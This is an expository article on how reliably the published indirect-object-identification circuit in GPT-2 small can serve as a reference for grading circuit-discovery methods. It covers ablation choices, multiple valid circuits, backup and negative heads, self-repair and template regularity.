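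CircuitKIT is a library of 13 search algorithms. Seth and colleagues have tried six of them on several families of models, but the only validation they report for the other seven is on IOI in GPT-2. To test whether the first six recover the correct circuit, they took each algorithm's 15 highest-ranked components and counted how many were among 15 heads from the IOI paper. They report the overlap as recall, the share of the reference heads that an algorithm found, and as a Jaccard index, the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either list. Nine matches give a recall of 9/15, or 0.60, and a Jaccard index of 9/21, or 0.43.

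They compare these scores with two measures of faithfulness. The first uses activation patching to determine how much of the behaviour the circuit recovers, and the second replaces everything outside the circuit with zeros.

| Algorithm | Reference heads found, of 15 | Recovery by patching | Faithfulness with zeros | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.000 | 0.883 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.000 | 0.698 | 87 |
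| EAP-GP (a variant with a curved path between prompts) | 10 | 1.000 | 0.217 | 140 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.490 | 0.709 | 63 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.208 | 0.039 | 3,322 |
| CD-T (contextual decomposition) | 0 | 0.894 | 1.000 | 25 |

ACDC found nine heads with no false positives in its own paper, but it finds only two in the comparison by Seth and colleagues. They attribute this to their procedure, which requires every algorithm to return the same number of nodes, whereas ACDC selects edges and does not fix the number in advance. IBCircuit outperformed attribution patching in its own paper but falls well behind EAP in this comparison. All of these results concern one task in one model, so the differences must come from how each team ran the methods and counted the matches.

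CD-T, the strangest case, splits every activation into a part relevant to the answer and a part that is not, and follows both through the model. Its circuit shares no heads with the reference, yet by both measures it reproduces most or all of the behaviour. Twelve of its 15 components are MLPs, but the list Seth and colleagues used contains only heads, so those twelve could not count as correct. The answer key Conmy and colleagues made from the same reference circuit counts all connections between the MLPs and the IOI heads as correct.

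## Is the published circuit reliable enough to grade other methods?

When a method's circuit differs from the reference circuit, either could be wrong. Good evidence supports the reference, but Wang and colleagues reported that it failed their hardest test. The circuit can be a useful explanation even if it has gaps, but to grade other methods it has to be right about every head it includes or leaves out.

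### How the circuit did on its own tests

The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, about 3.10 out of 3.56. The MLPs kept running during this test, so the score measures the 26 heads and the MLPs together. Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of −1.1 for the model without the MLPs after the first one.

The reference therefore can't be used to judge whether a method was right to include a particular MLP. It can also mislead about connections between heads. Path patching counts a route through an MLP as direct, so an arrow in the published diagram may represent such a route. But the answer key used for ACDC converts every arrow into direct edges, so a method that correctly kept the route through the MLP and dropped the direct edge would be scored lower.

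The completeness results were mixed. The circuit and the model scored similarly when both lost a random subset of heads or a whole class. But the greedy search found sets of heads whose removal made their scores differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the intact model's preference for "Mary". One set consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not say what such sets had in common. The search was also short, with ten runs that each considered ten randomly chosen heads at a time, so larger differences may exist.

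A gap of this size suggests that the model has ways of doing the task that the list of heads does not capture. If a method returns a head outside the list, that head might be a mistake or one of the missing parts, but an overlap score counts it as a mistake either way.

Wang and colleagues also built a simpler "naive" circuit for comparison. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous-token heads, and two heads each from the induction and duplicate-token classes. It came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit's 0.46. It did worse on completeness, since removing random subsets of heads or whole classes lowered its performance much more than the model's. When the greedy search chose which heads to remove, the two circuits did about equally badly.

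Most search methods look for a small circuit that behaves like the model, and by that standard the naive circuit is a better answer than the published one. Yet a method that returned exactly the naive circuit's 13 heads would find only half of the heads in the published circuit. This shortfall would reflect a difference in aims, because the published circuit includes heads that matter only when others are removed.

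Minimality is easier to pass, because the researcher may remove other heads first. Every head in the circuit passed with a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but the sizes vary a great deal:

| Head tested | Heads removed first | Logit difference before | Logit difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (duplicate-token) | The other two duplicate-token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 7.9 (S-inhibition) | The other three S-inhibition heads | 0.92 | 0.24 |
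| 9.6 (name mover) | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 9.0 (backup name mover) | Other name movers and the negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Removing name mover 9.6 made the circuit slightly better at the task, but the head still passed the test because the test counts changes in either direction. Head 9.0 passed with a change of 0.04. An overlap score gives a method the same credit for finding head 9.0 as for finding head 0.1, whose removal lowered performance by 1.30.

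The results also cover only the heads inside the circuit. Some of the 118 heads outside it might have passed too, especially by a margin as small as 0.04. Wang and colleagues say that they kept eight backup name movers above an arbitrary threshold, and that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit. That is reasonable in an explanation, but these heads make up nearly a third of the circuit, and a somewhat different set could have been used to grade other methods.

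### How the score changes with the test

The figure of 87% also depends on how one runs the test. Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes in any experiment that tests a circuit by ablation. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that had made the same six choices. The IOI and ACDC studies differ on four of them:

| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit | ACDC |
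|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, MLPs, neurons or learned features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, a mean, or the value from another prompt | Mean | Value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All, or only some | Only some | All |
| Direction | Corrupt a normal run or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt | Corrupt |
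| What to change | The circuit or everything outside it | Everything outside | Everything outside |

The difference is smaller for the search that produced the circuit, since path patching, like ACDC, substitutes values from another prompt along particular connections. Wang and colleagues thus tested the circuit with a different method from the one they used to find it.

Miller and colleagues then tested the same circuit with different settings. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with means, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Scores also fell when the test ignored which token positions belonged to the circuit. Across the combinations of settings, scores ranged from below zero, where the ablated model preferred the wrong name, to above 100%.

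The test that best matches the published claim ablates edges and treats each token position separately. The median score on that test was well over 100%, which means the circuit alone favours "Mary" by more than the full model does. The circuit therefore probably leaves out something that normally reduces that preference.

Even the arithmetic matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took a percentage. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they took a percentage for each prompt and then averaged. Suppose that on two prompts the model's logit differences are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1:

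average first: (4 + 1) / (5 + 0.5) = 91%

percentage first: (80% + 200%) / 2 = 140%

The second method gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers either name. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that one prompt scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which reflect division by a small number more than the circuit's quality. But scores on ordinary prompts also varied widely, with the middle half of the scores spanning up to 50 percentage points. A circuit may match the model on average partly because prompts on which its difference is too large cancel out prompts on which it is too small.

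The score also rose with the number of ABC sentences used to compute the means. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each template.

The choice of replacement value also changes what counts as failure. In another test, Miller and colleagues had the open model Pythia-2.8B predict which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all the relevant activations with means, the model was right about a third of the time, which is chance. When they used values from an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those values carried a wrong answer.

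These experiments change the score of a fixed circuit. Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit with other settings, but the IOI experiments do not test this directly. To test it, Miller and colleagues used a model whose workings they knew completely.

### A compiled model with two correct answers

The model is one of the two compiled transformers from the ACDC paper. It takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are x. For "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. It uses only one attention head and one MLP, so there are few edges to consider.

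One edge runs from the input straight to the attention head, which uses it only for the position of each letter. These positions don't depend on what the letters are. If a researcher replaces the edge's value with its value on another string, the positions stay the same and the model works as before, so the edge seems not to matter. If the researcher replaces the value with zero, the head loses the positions and the model breaks, so the edge is clearly part of the circuit.

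Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as correct, which is right for zero ablation. But the three algorithms they compared, ACDC, SP and HISP, replaced activations with values from other prompts or estimated the effect of doing this. As a result, all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the ablation and adapted SP and HISP to select edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both on this model and on the other compiled model, which reverses a list. This helps explain why ACDC had scored much worse on the list-reversing model with values from other prompts than with zeros.

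Here everyone agrees on how the model works, but there are still two correct circuits, depending on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. For IOI, researchers similarly have to decide whether the circuit should include the parts that make the model output a name at all. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want to include those parts, and mean ablation for those who only want to know how the model picks between the names. A method that uses zero ablation and returns extra components may be correctly answering the broader question. Miller and colleagues also warn that overlap with a reference circuit can be misleading when the reference comes from a different kind of ablation.

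### Finding the right parts without the right behaviour

Even if the reference circuit were perfect, a high overlap score would not show that a method's circuit works. Hanna and colleagues concluded that overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness after comparing circuits from EAP with circuits from its variant EAP-IG. Both kinds had high node overlap with reference circuits, but those from EAP-IG were more faithful.

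A method can find most of a circuit's heads and still miss one that the task depends on. If a circuit is a chain of ten heads, each passing its result to the next, a method that finds nine of them has an overlap of 90%. But if the missing head is in the middle, nothing from the first half of the chain reaches the second half, and the circuit can't do the task. Hanna and colleagues remove such disconnected parts before they test a circuit, because a component that receives only corrupted inputs behaves as it would outside the circuit.

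Counting nodes also ignores how they are connected. A circuit could contain all 26 IOI heads, and so get a perfect score for nodes, but lack the edges that carry the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers. Without those edges, the name movers would not receive the signal that shifts their attention away from the repeated name.

The two measures also rank algorithms differently in the CircuitKIT results. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the algorithm that found the most reference heads had the second-lowest faithfulness, and the one that found none had the highest. This shows that the ranking can reverse depending on the measure, but not which circuit is better, because zero ablation is a harsh test.

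### More than one circuit for the same task

Grading a method against a reference circuit assumes that there is only one circuit to find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption by looking for circuits that do the same task with different edges.

They started from DiscoGP, a method that learns a score for every edge and keeps those with high scores. It rewards circuits that do the task, have few edges, and leave the rest of the model unable to do it. After finding one circuit, R, they ran the search again with an added penalty for reusing its edges:

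penalty = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Here lₑ is an edge's learned score, σ converts it into a number between 0 and 1, and |E| is the number of edges in the model. The penalty increases as the second circuit relies more on edges from the first.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the correct name above the other name on every test sentence. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. It is about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random selections of the same sizes would share, but it is still very small.

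The result puts a limit on what any single answer key can do. Take the key of 1,041 edges that Conmy and colleagues built. An edge of the key can count for both circuits only if it is one of the 96 they share, so

edges found by A + edges found by B ≤ 1,041 + 96 = 1,137

At least one of the circuits therefore contains at most 568 of the key's edges, or 55%. A method that returned that circuit would get a mediocre overlap score despite perfect accuracy. The same limit applies to any other key of that size.

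The penalty was only one cause of the low overlap. Two DiscoGP runs that differed only in their random starting point shared 18.5% of their edges. Over 20 such runs, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit, while 6,560 appeared in at least one. ACDC also gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it tested the heads within a layer, although that order has no meaning in the model. Its circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges were common to all runs. They also found that EAP selected different edges when only the names in the sentences changed.

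The two low-overlap circuits look more alike when compared by nodes, with 64.2% in common. But each contains around 70% of the model's nodes, and two random selections of that size would have about 54% in common.

Chen and colleagues argue that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model at once. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that different circuits can pass the test. When they ran the model with the first circuit's edges removed, its accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. One would expect an independent mechanism to keep working. Either the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off.

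The number of circuits also depends on how closely they must match the model. The main experiments required only that "Mary" score higher than "John". Chen and colleagues tried two objectives with Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. When the circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges. When it had to match the model's whole output distribution, measured by KL divergence, the least similar pair shared 34%. The stricter objective rules out more of the alternatives, but the circuits it finds can still differ substantially.

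The paper includes a proof that such alternatives should exist, but its experiments are stronger evidence. The proof treats each edge as adding a fixed amount to the output, then counts the possible circuits. If there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs, two circuits must give nearly the same output, and with enough circuits, two that do so will have few edges in common. This shows that the two circuits agree with each other. The proof assumes, however, that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's, which is what a researcher would want to find out.

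Their smallest circuit shows that accuracy can be a weak test. It has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With all other edges zeroed, it chose the correct name 86.7% of the time. In the reference circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to.

A likely explanation is that the head, with nothing reaching its queries or keys, spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. It then lowers the score of every name it attends to, and "John" is lowered more because it appears twice. "Mary" would then score higher even without the S-inhibition heads or the main name movers. If so, the three edges can produce the right answer from pieces of GPT-2 small, but they are little evidence of how the intact model produces it.

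Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain, because once the head's edge to the output is gone, cutting its input as well should affect only the last few components.

### An answer that language models already know

The IOI circuit has been public since 2022, and language models have been trained on text about it. This is a problem now that researchers use language models as agents for interpretability work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem using an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

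For each of six published circuits, the researchers gave the agent the circuit's components and 20 example prompts, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could inspect where a head attends, see which words the head's output favours, and run activation patching on sentences it wrote itself. It proposed several hypotheses at a time and designed experiments to distinguish them, continuing until it reached a conclusion. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles. The IOI list had 18 heads because it left out the backup name movers.

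A second model, GPT-5, graded the results by matching each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper. Haklay and colleagues also tested a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. Both systems came fairly close to the human explanations, and the agent did no better overall than the simpler system.

The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without experiments or web access. Its printed answer named all the reference heads in five classes: name movers, S-inhibition heads, duplicate-token heads, previous-token heads and induction heads. It also wrongly listed 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate-token heads, though 2.2 is in the circuit under another class. In an overlap test, this list would have matched 16 of the 26 heads with one false positive, without Claude looking at the model.

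GPT-5, the judge, was less accurate when recalling the circuit. It correctly identified heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers and 10.7 as a negative name mover, but it listed the wrong head as an S-inhibition head and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

Claude knew the published answers, but this was not obvious from the agent's work. Claude did not mention recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. One exception came from the simpler system, which described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. The systems' answers were also imperfect.

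To see how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results. They mixed each real result with a shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) · original + α · shuffled

The accuracy of both systems fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so they were using the evidence. If Claude were simply reciting, its answers should have stayed good however high α was. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have been filling gaps from memory, or it may have seen the pattern through the noise. The results are consistent with both explanations.

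A model that knows the field can also guess much of a published circuit, because only a few circuits have been studied in detail and they tend to use similar parts. On a task about which object is in which box, Claude said that it did not know the published circuit, but it often guessed an account close to it.

The published circuit can influence the results of an algorithm such as ACDC or EAP because the people who choose its threshold, counterfactual prompts and measure of performance can see which settings bring the results closer to that circuit. This gives a method an advantage on IOI that it would not have on a task nobody has studied.

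Haklay and colleagues also found that a human label can be doubtful. In an IOI circuit that other researchers had described in Pythia-160M, head 2.6 was labelled a previous-token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

As an alternative to published labels, they proposed a test based on swapping. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. They swapped the weights that decide where each head attends (KQ), then separately those that decide what it writes (OV), and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

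distance = ½ (√JSD for KQ + √JSD for OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. A good grouping puts nearby heads in the same group. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, and is higher when heads are closer to their own group than to others. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the published classes scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups and an average of 0.03 for the agent's groups. The distances are computed without human labels, so this result gives some independent support for Wang and colleagues' classification of the heads.

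On this circuit, groupings that scored well on the swap test tended to agree with the published classes, with a rank correlation of 0.74. For the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.03. Checking the swap test only on this circuit might therefore make it look well validated.

### What the reference can still catch

Researchers can still use the IOI circuit to identify very bad methods, even though it contains errors. The case for this is strongest for the heads whose behaviour Wang and colleagues confirmed on other text. They ran GPT-2 small on random tokens repeated in the same order, with no names or sentences. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three at attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five at the induction pattern. The evidence for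 the main name movers comes from a separate test of what they copy. If a method ranks most of these heads no higher than randomly chosen ones, something has probably gone wrong.

The published circuit is an imperfect reference, but comparing methods against it can still expose a large failure. In CircuitKIT, ACDC scored only about as well as a random choice of 15 components would have, which pointed to a problem with the way the library ran ACDC. A claim that EAP-GP is better than EAP because it found one more head would be much harder to defend.

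The reference circuit also helps when a faithfulness test is too easy. The three-edge circuit contains only one of the reference's 26 heads, and that head normally works against the correct answer. Judged only by its 86.7% accuracy, the three-edge circuit might seem a remarkably compact explanation of IOI.

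## How do the backup and negative heads distort a method's score?

Ten of the 26 heads in the reference circuit are hard to find by looking for heads that help the model answer "Mary". The eight backup name movers contribute little while the main name movers are working, and the two negative name movers lower the model's score for "Mary". Most search methods keep heads whose removal hurts performance, so they tend to miss one or both groups and score lower as a result.

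### How the backup heads came to light

Several classes in the circuit contain more than one head doing the same job, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They removed the three they had found all at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the model without those three, the largest effects came from heads that had barely affected the output before.

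The eight backup heads are those that had effects above 2% and did not already belong to another class. They responded similarly to one experiment but behave differently in the intact model. Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble the main name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, 11.2 favours "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal of the name movers on their own prompts. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups therefore already contribute in the intact model, but they contribute much more once the name movers are gone. When Gong and colleagues also held the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond to the removal, the logit difference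 fell by another 0.57.

### An invented example with one backup

An invented model with three heads shows why such heads are hard to find. The main head adds 4 to the logit difference. The backup head adds 3.8, but only if the main head is missing. The third head does nothing. Let a be 1 if the main head is present and 0 if it is not, and let b do the same for the backup:

logit difference = 4a + 3.8b(1 − a)

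The intact model has a logit difference of 4. Removing the main head lowers it to 3.8, a fall of 5%, and removing both heads lowers it to 0. The table lists the fall in logit difference that each approach would report. When the search removes heads in sequence, it permanently deletes a head if the fall is below 0.5.

| Approach | Main head | Backup head | Idle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one head at a time | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
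| Estimate each effect from the gradient | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove in sequence, backup first | 4 (keep) | 0 (delete) | 0 (delete) |
| Remove in sequence, main head first | 0.2 (delete) | 3.8 (keep) | 0 (delete) |
| Learn a mask over all heads | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| Remove each head once the main head is gone | – | 3.8 | 0 |

When heads are removed one at a time, the main head looks almost unimportant and the backup looks exactly like the idle head. Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen with any score that uses only a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone from the intact model, because a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can be identical on all three.

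The gradient gives the main head a score of 0.2, which is its direct effect of 4 minus the 3.8 that the backup would restore. In a real model the gradient only approximates these quantities. If it overestimated the backup's share by 5%, the 3.8 would become 3.99 and the main head's score would shrink to 0.01. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found such cancellations in Pythia-12B, an open model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. Their remedy, GradDrop, reruns the gradient calculation with a different layer blocked each time and averages the absolute values of the results. In the invented model, the run that blocks the backup's layer would give the main head its full score of 4. The backup would still score 0, because changing its output slightly makes no difference while the main head is there.

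When either of two heads is enough, a search that tests them one at a time keeps whichever it tests last. Conmy and colleagues saw this with ACDC in a tiny transformer they had built with two such heads (an OR gate). ACDC deleted the first head it tested and kept the other. HISP, which relies on gradients, kept neither, and SP, which learns a mask, kept one along with several unnecessary parts.

The score also depends on whether the search removes heads or edges. Suppose the invented main head has one edge to the output and another to the backup. Cutting only the edge to the output lowers the logit difference by the full 4, because the backup still receives its usual signal and stays inactive. This helps explain how Wang and colleagues could find the name movers, since path patching held the other heads at their normal values. Cutting the backup's edge to the output still changes nothing.

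A learned mask trades performance against size. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each point of lost logit difference and 0.5 for each head kept. The total penalty is then 1 for keeping both working heads, 0.5 for the main head alone, 0.7 for the backup alone, and 4 for neither. The best mask contains only the main head, but a search that arrives at the backup alone can get stuck there, because adding the main head would increase the size penalty by 0.5 and reduce the performance penalty by only 0.2.

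Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that the smallest circuit that matches a model needs only one branch of each OR gate. Any method that rewards small, faithful circuits therefore also rewards dropping the other branches. They propose running each search twice, once by corrupting parts of a normal run and once by restoring parts of a corrupted run. The second search finds both branches if both heads always write their signal and a later component needs only one. It would miss the invented backup, because it restores each head's output from the normal run, where the backup wrote nothing.

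### What the backup heads cost a method on IOI

A method that found every head in the reference circuit except the backups would find 18 of 26, or 69%. It would also miss at least 32 of the reference circuit's 124 edges between heads, because those 32 run from the S-inhibition heads to the backups.

Whether a method should lose points for omitting the backup heads depends on its purpose. Leaving them out matters little if the goal is to learn which heads produce "Mary" in an ordinary run, but they are needed to predict what the model will do without its name movers.

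Gong and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well several methods separate the eight backups from the other 133 heads, leaving out the three name movers.

| How the method ranks heads | AUC for the backup heads |
|---|---|
| Removing one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| EAP-IG | 0.581 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Gradient, after removing the name movers | 0.767 |
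| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Gong and colleagues' own method, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of removing each head before and after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the invented model, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 3.8 while the idle head's stays at 0. The growth on IOI was specific to the name movers. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage, the AUC fell to 0.40.

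The 0.941 depends on the user telling the method which heads are the main ones, which on a new task would already require a partial circuit. Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads became more important, so the method is partly graded against the results of a similar procedure. A score that followed the original procedure more closely, by tracking the change in each head's direct effect on the two names, reached 0.971.

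Some evidence also suggests that the eight published backup heads are not the eight that compensate most for the loss of the name movers. Gong and colleagues held the top eight heads from their own ranking at their normal outputs after removing the name movers. The logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the published backups. A method could therefore score lower for choosing heads that compensate more than the published ones.

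### Negative heads and scores above 100%

Negative name movers cause a different problem, because removing them makes the model better at the task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the name movers add 5 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 1.5. The full model scores 3.5. A circuit without the negative heads scores 5, so it "recovers" 143% of the model's logit difference (5/3.5).

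ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold when Conmy and colleagues had it maximise the logit difference. They considered having it match the model's logit difference instead, but found this unstable. Once a circuit scores above the model, deleting a useful head brings it closer to the target, so the search discards parts it would have kept if the circuit had scored below the model. The result then depends heavily on the order in which ACDC tests the parts.

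Even with KL divergence, which avoids this problem, ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very small thresholds, such as 0.00398, possibly because the two heads compensate for each other. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that when head 10.7 was removed, head 11.10 often suppressed more. Removing either head alone would then understate the pair's combined effect.

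Methods that ignore the sign of an effect, such as EAP and HISP, have less trouble with these heads. This may partly explain why HISP beat ACDC on IOI when both used the logit difference. If so, some of the gap between them reflects how each treats harmful heads, and is weak evidence of which method traces the rest of the circuit better.

A circuit can omit both negative and helpful heads and still get a good faithfulness score. Leaving out negative heads raises its logit difference, and leaving out helpful ones lowers it, so the two errors can cancel. This may be why the 13-head naive circuit, which has no negative or backup heads, came closer to the model's logit difference than the full circuit did.

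### What a negative head does on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues guessed that the model learns negative heads, which work against the right answer, because they make its predictions less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues looked for an explanation outside IOI by studying head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" reports that the main function of head 10.7 is copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", which has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". It does the same to "Mary" on IOI. The correct answer in an IOI sentence is always a name that has already appeared, so a head that usually prevents bad copying looks harmful on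 every example.

To see how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues restricted it to copy suppression. It could read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could only lower the score of the token it read from. They then compared the restricted head with one whose direct effect they had replaced by its mean:

effect explained = 1 − D(restricted) / D(mean-ablated)

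D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The result was 76.9%, which is high for one simple description of a head's behavior across general text.

The head's effect on confidence also fits the hedging idea. GPT-2 small is slightly overconfident, and removing the direct effect of head 10.7 meaningfully changed its measured confidence. McDougall and colleagues write that the model became underconfident, which is unexpected on a simple account and conflicts with their plot and description, where the head reduces overconfidence. They leave open whether such heads form because they improve calibration or whether calibration is a side effect of suppressing copies.

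Copy suppression also accounts for some of what happens when the name movers go. With nothing predicting "Mary" strongly, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less. McDougall and colleagues calculated each later head's share of the compensation as

share = (contribution after removal − contribution before) / total change over all later heads

and found that the two negative heads supplied 39% of it. The small fall in the logit difference is therefore not the work of the backup heads alone. The two kinds respond to the name movers in opposite ways. When a name mover copies "Mary", the backups attend to "Mary" less and the negative heads attend to it more.

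### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it also occurs outside IOI. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer. Later MLPs that normally lowered the answer's score also lowered it by less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

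Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards it for coping with damage. McGrath and colleagues say that self-repair in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout, disproves this hypothesis. It shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout could still have made it stronger in GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression is weaker in the Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But those models differ from GPT-2 in other ways, including how they represent input and output tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout.

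Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from selected prompts to ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found this in many later-layer heads across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

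Some self-repair happens without another component compensating for the removed head. Before computing the logits, LayerNorm divides the model's final running sum by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the sum smaller, so the divisor shrinks and everything that remains has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. It does not fully account for the backup heads on IOI. When Gong and colleagues held the LayerNorm scaling fixed, the published backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, and the AUC for finding them rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

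Rushing and Nanda also saw backup name movers move names on more general text without ablation. When they fed the backups the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. The distinction between main and backup name movers therefore depends partly on the IOI sentences, and a method run on other text could reasonably classify some of the backups as main name movers.

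Rushing and Nanda are still fairly optimistic about circuit discovery. A search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they would stay near the top even if self-repair hid half of their effect. McGrath and colleagues make a similar point about automated ablation. The argument is weaker where repair is nearly complete. Rushing and Nanda say this may happen on narrow tasks, and the name movers on IOI come close to it. Heads earlier in the circuit may be less affected, since Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that models do not repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads.

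Gong and colleagues tested whether their method for finding backup heads works beyond the eight published ones. In 12 experiments on IOI and repeated random text, they removed different groups of heads and compared the method's ranking of the remaining heads with a direct measure of how much each one compensated. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 experiments but averaged only 0.12. They also tested eight models from outside the GPT-2 family on an induction task. Adding the heads their method chose improved an incomplete circuit more than adding random heads did in all eight models. It also improved the circuit more than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads, a tougher comparison, in five of them.

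## What do the narrow sentence templates hide?

Wang and colleagues derived the IOI circuit from sentences that all follow one of 15 templates. Their lists of names, places and objects can fill the templates in millions of ways, but the sentence structure barely changes. Two names joined by "and" appear near the start, one of them appears again as the subject of a later clause, and the text stops after "to". Six of the 15 templates begin with "Then,".

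The subject gives an object to the other person in 13 of the 15 templates, although the IOI paper says this always happens. The other two have no object, as in "Then, Mary and John had a long argument, and afterwards John said to".

Each template comes in two name orders. The answer comes first in the ABBA order ("Mary and John … John") and second in the BABA order ("John and Mary … John"). The induction heads have to attend to a different word in each order, because the first "John" is followed by a verb such as "went" in ABBA and by "and" in BABA.

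### What the regularity makes easy

Wang and colleagues could average over each template separately when they ablated heads. The fifth word might be a verb in one template and a comma in another, so an average over both would mix two grammatical roles. An average within one template removes information about names but keeps the grammar. This is not possible on ordinary text, where few sentences share a structure.

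The templates also help researchers compare word positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full from partial alignment. The Greater-Than prompts are fully aligned because they share one template and every position has the same role in all of them. The IOI sentences are partially aligned. They vary in length, but Wang and colleagues identified five single-token roles that every sentence has: the indirect object, the first mention of the subject, the word after it, the second mention, and the final "to". These five are enough to build a circuit that distinguishes between positions.

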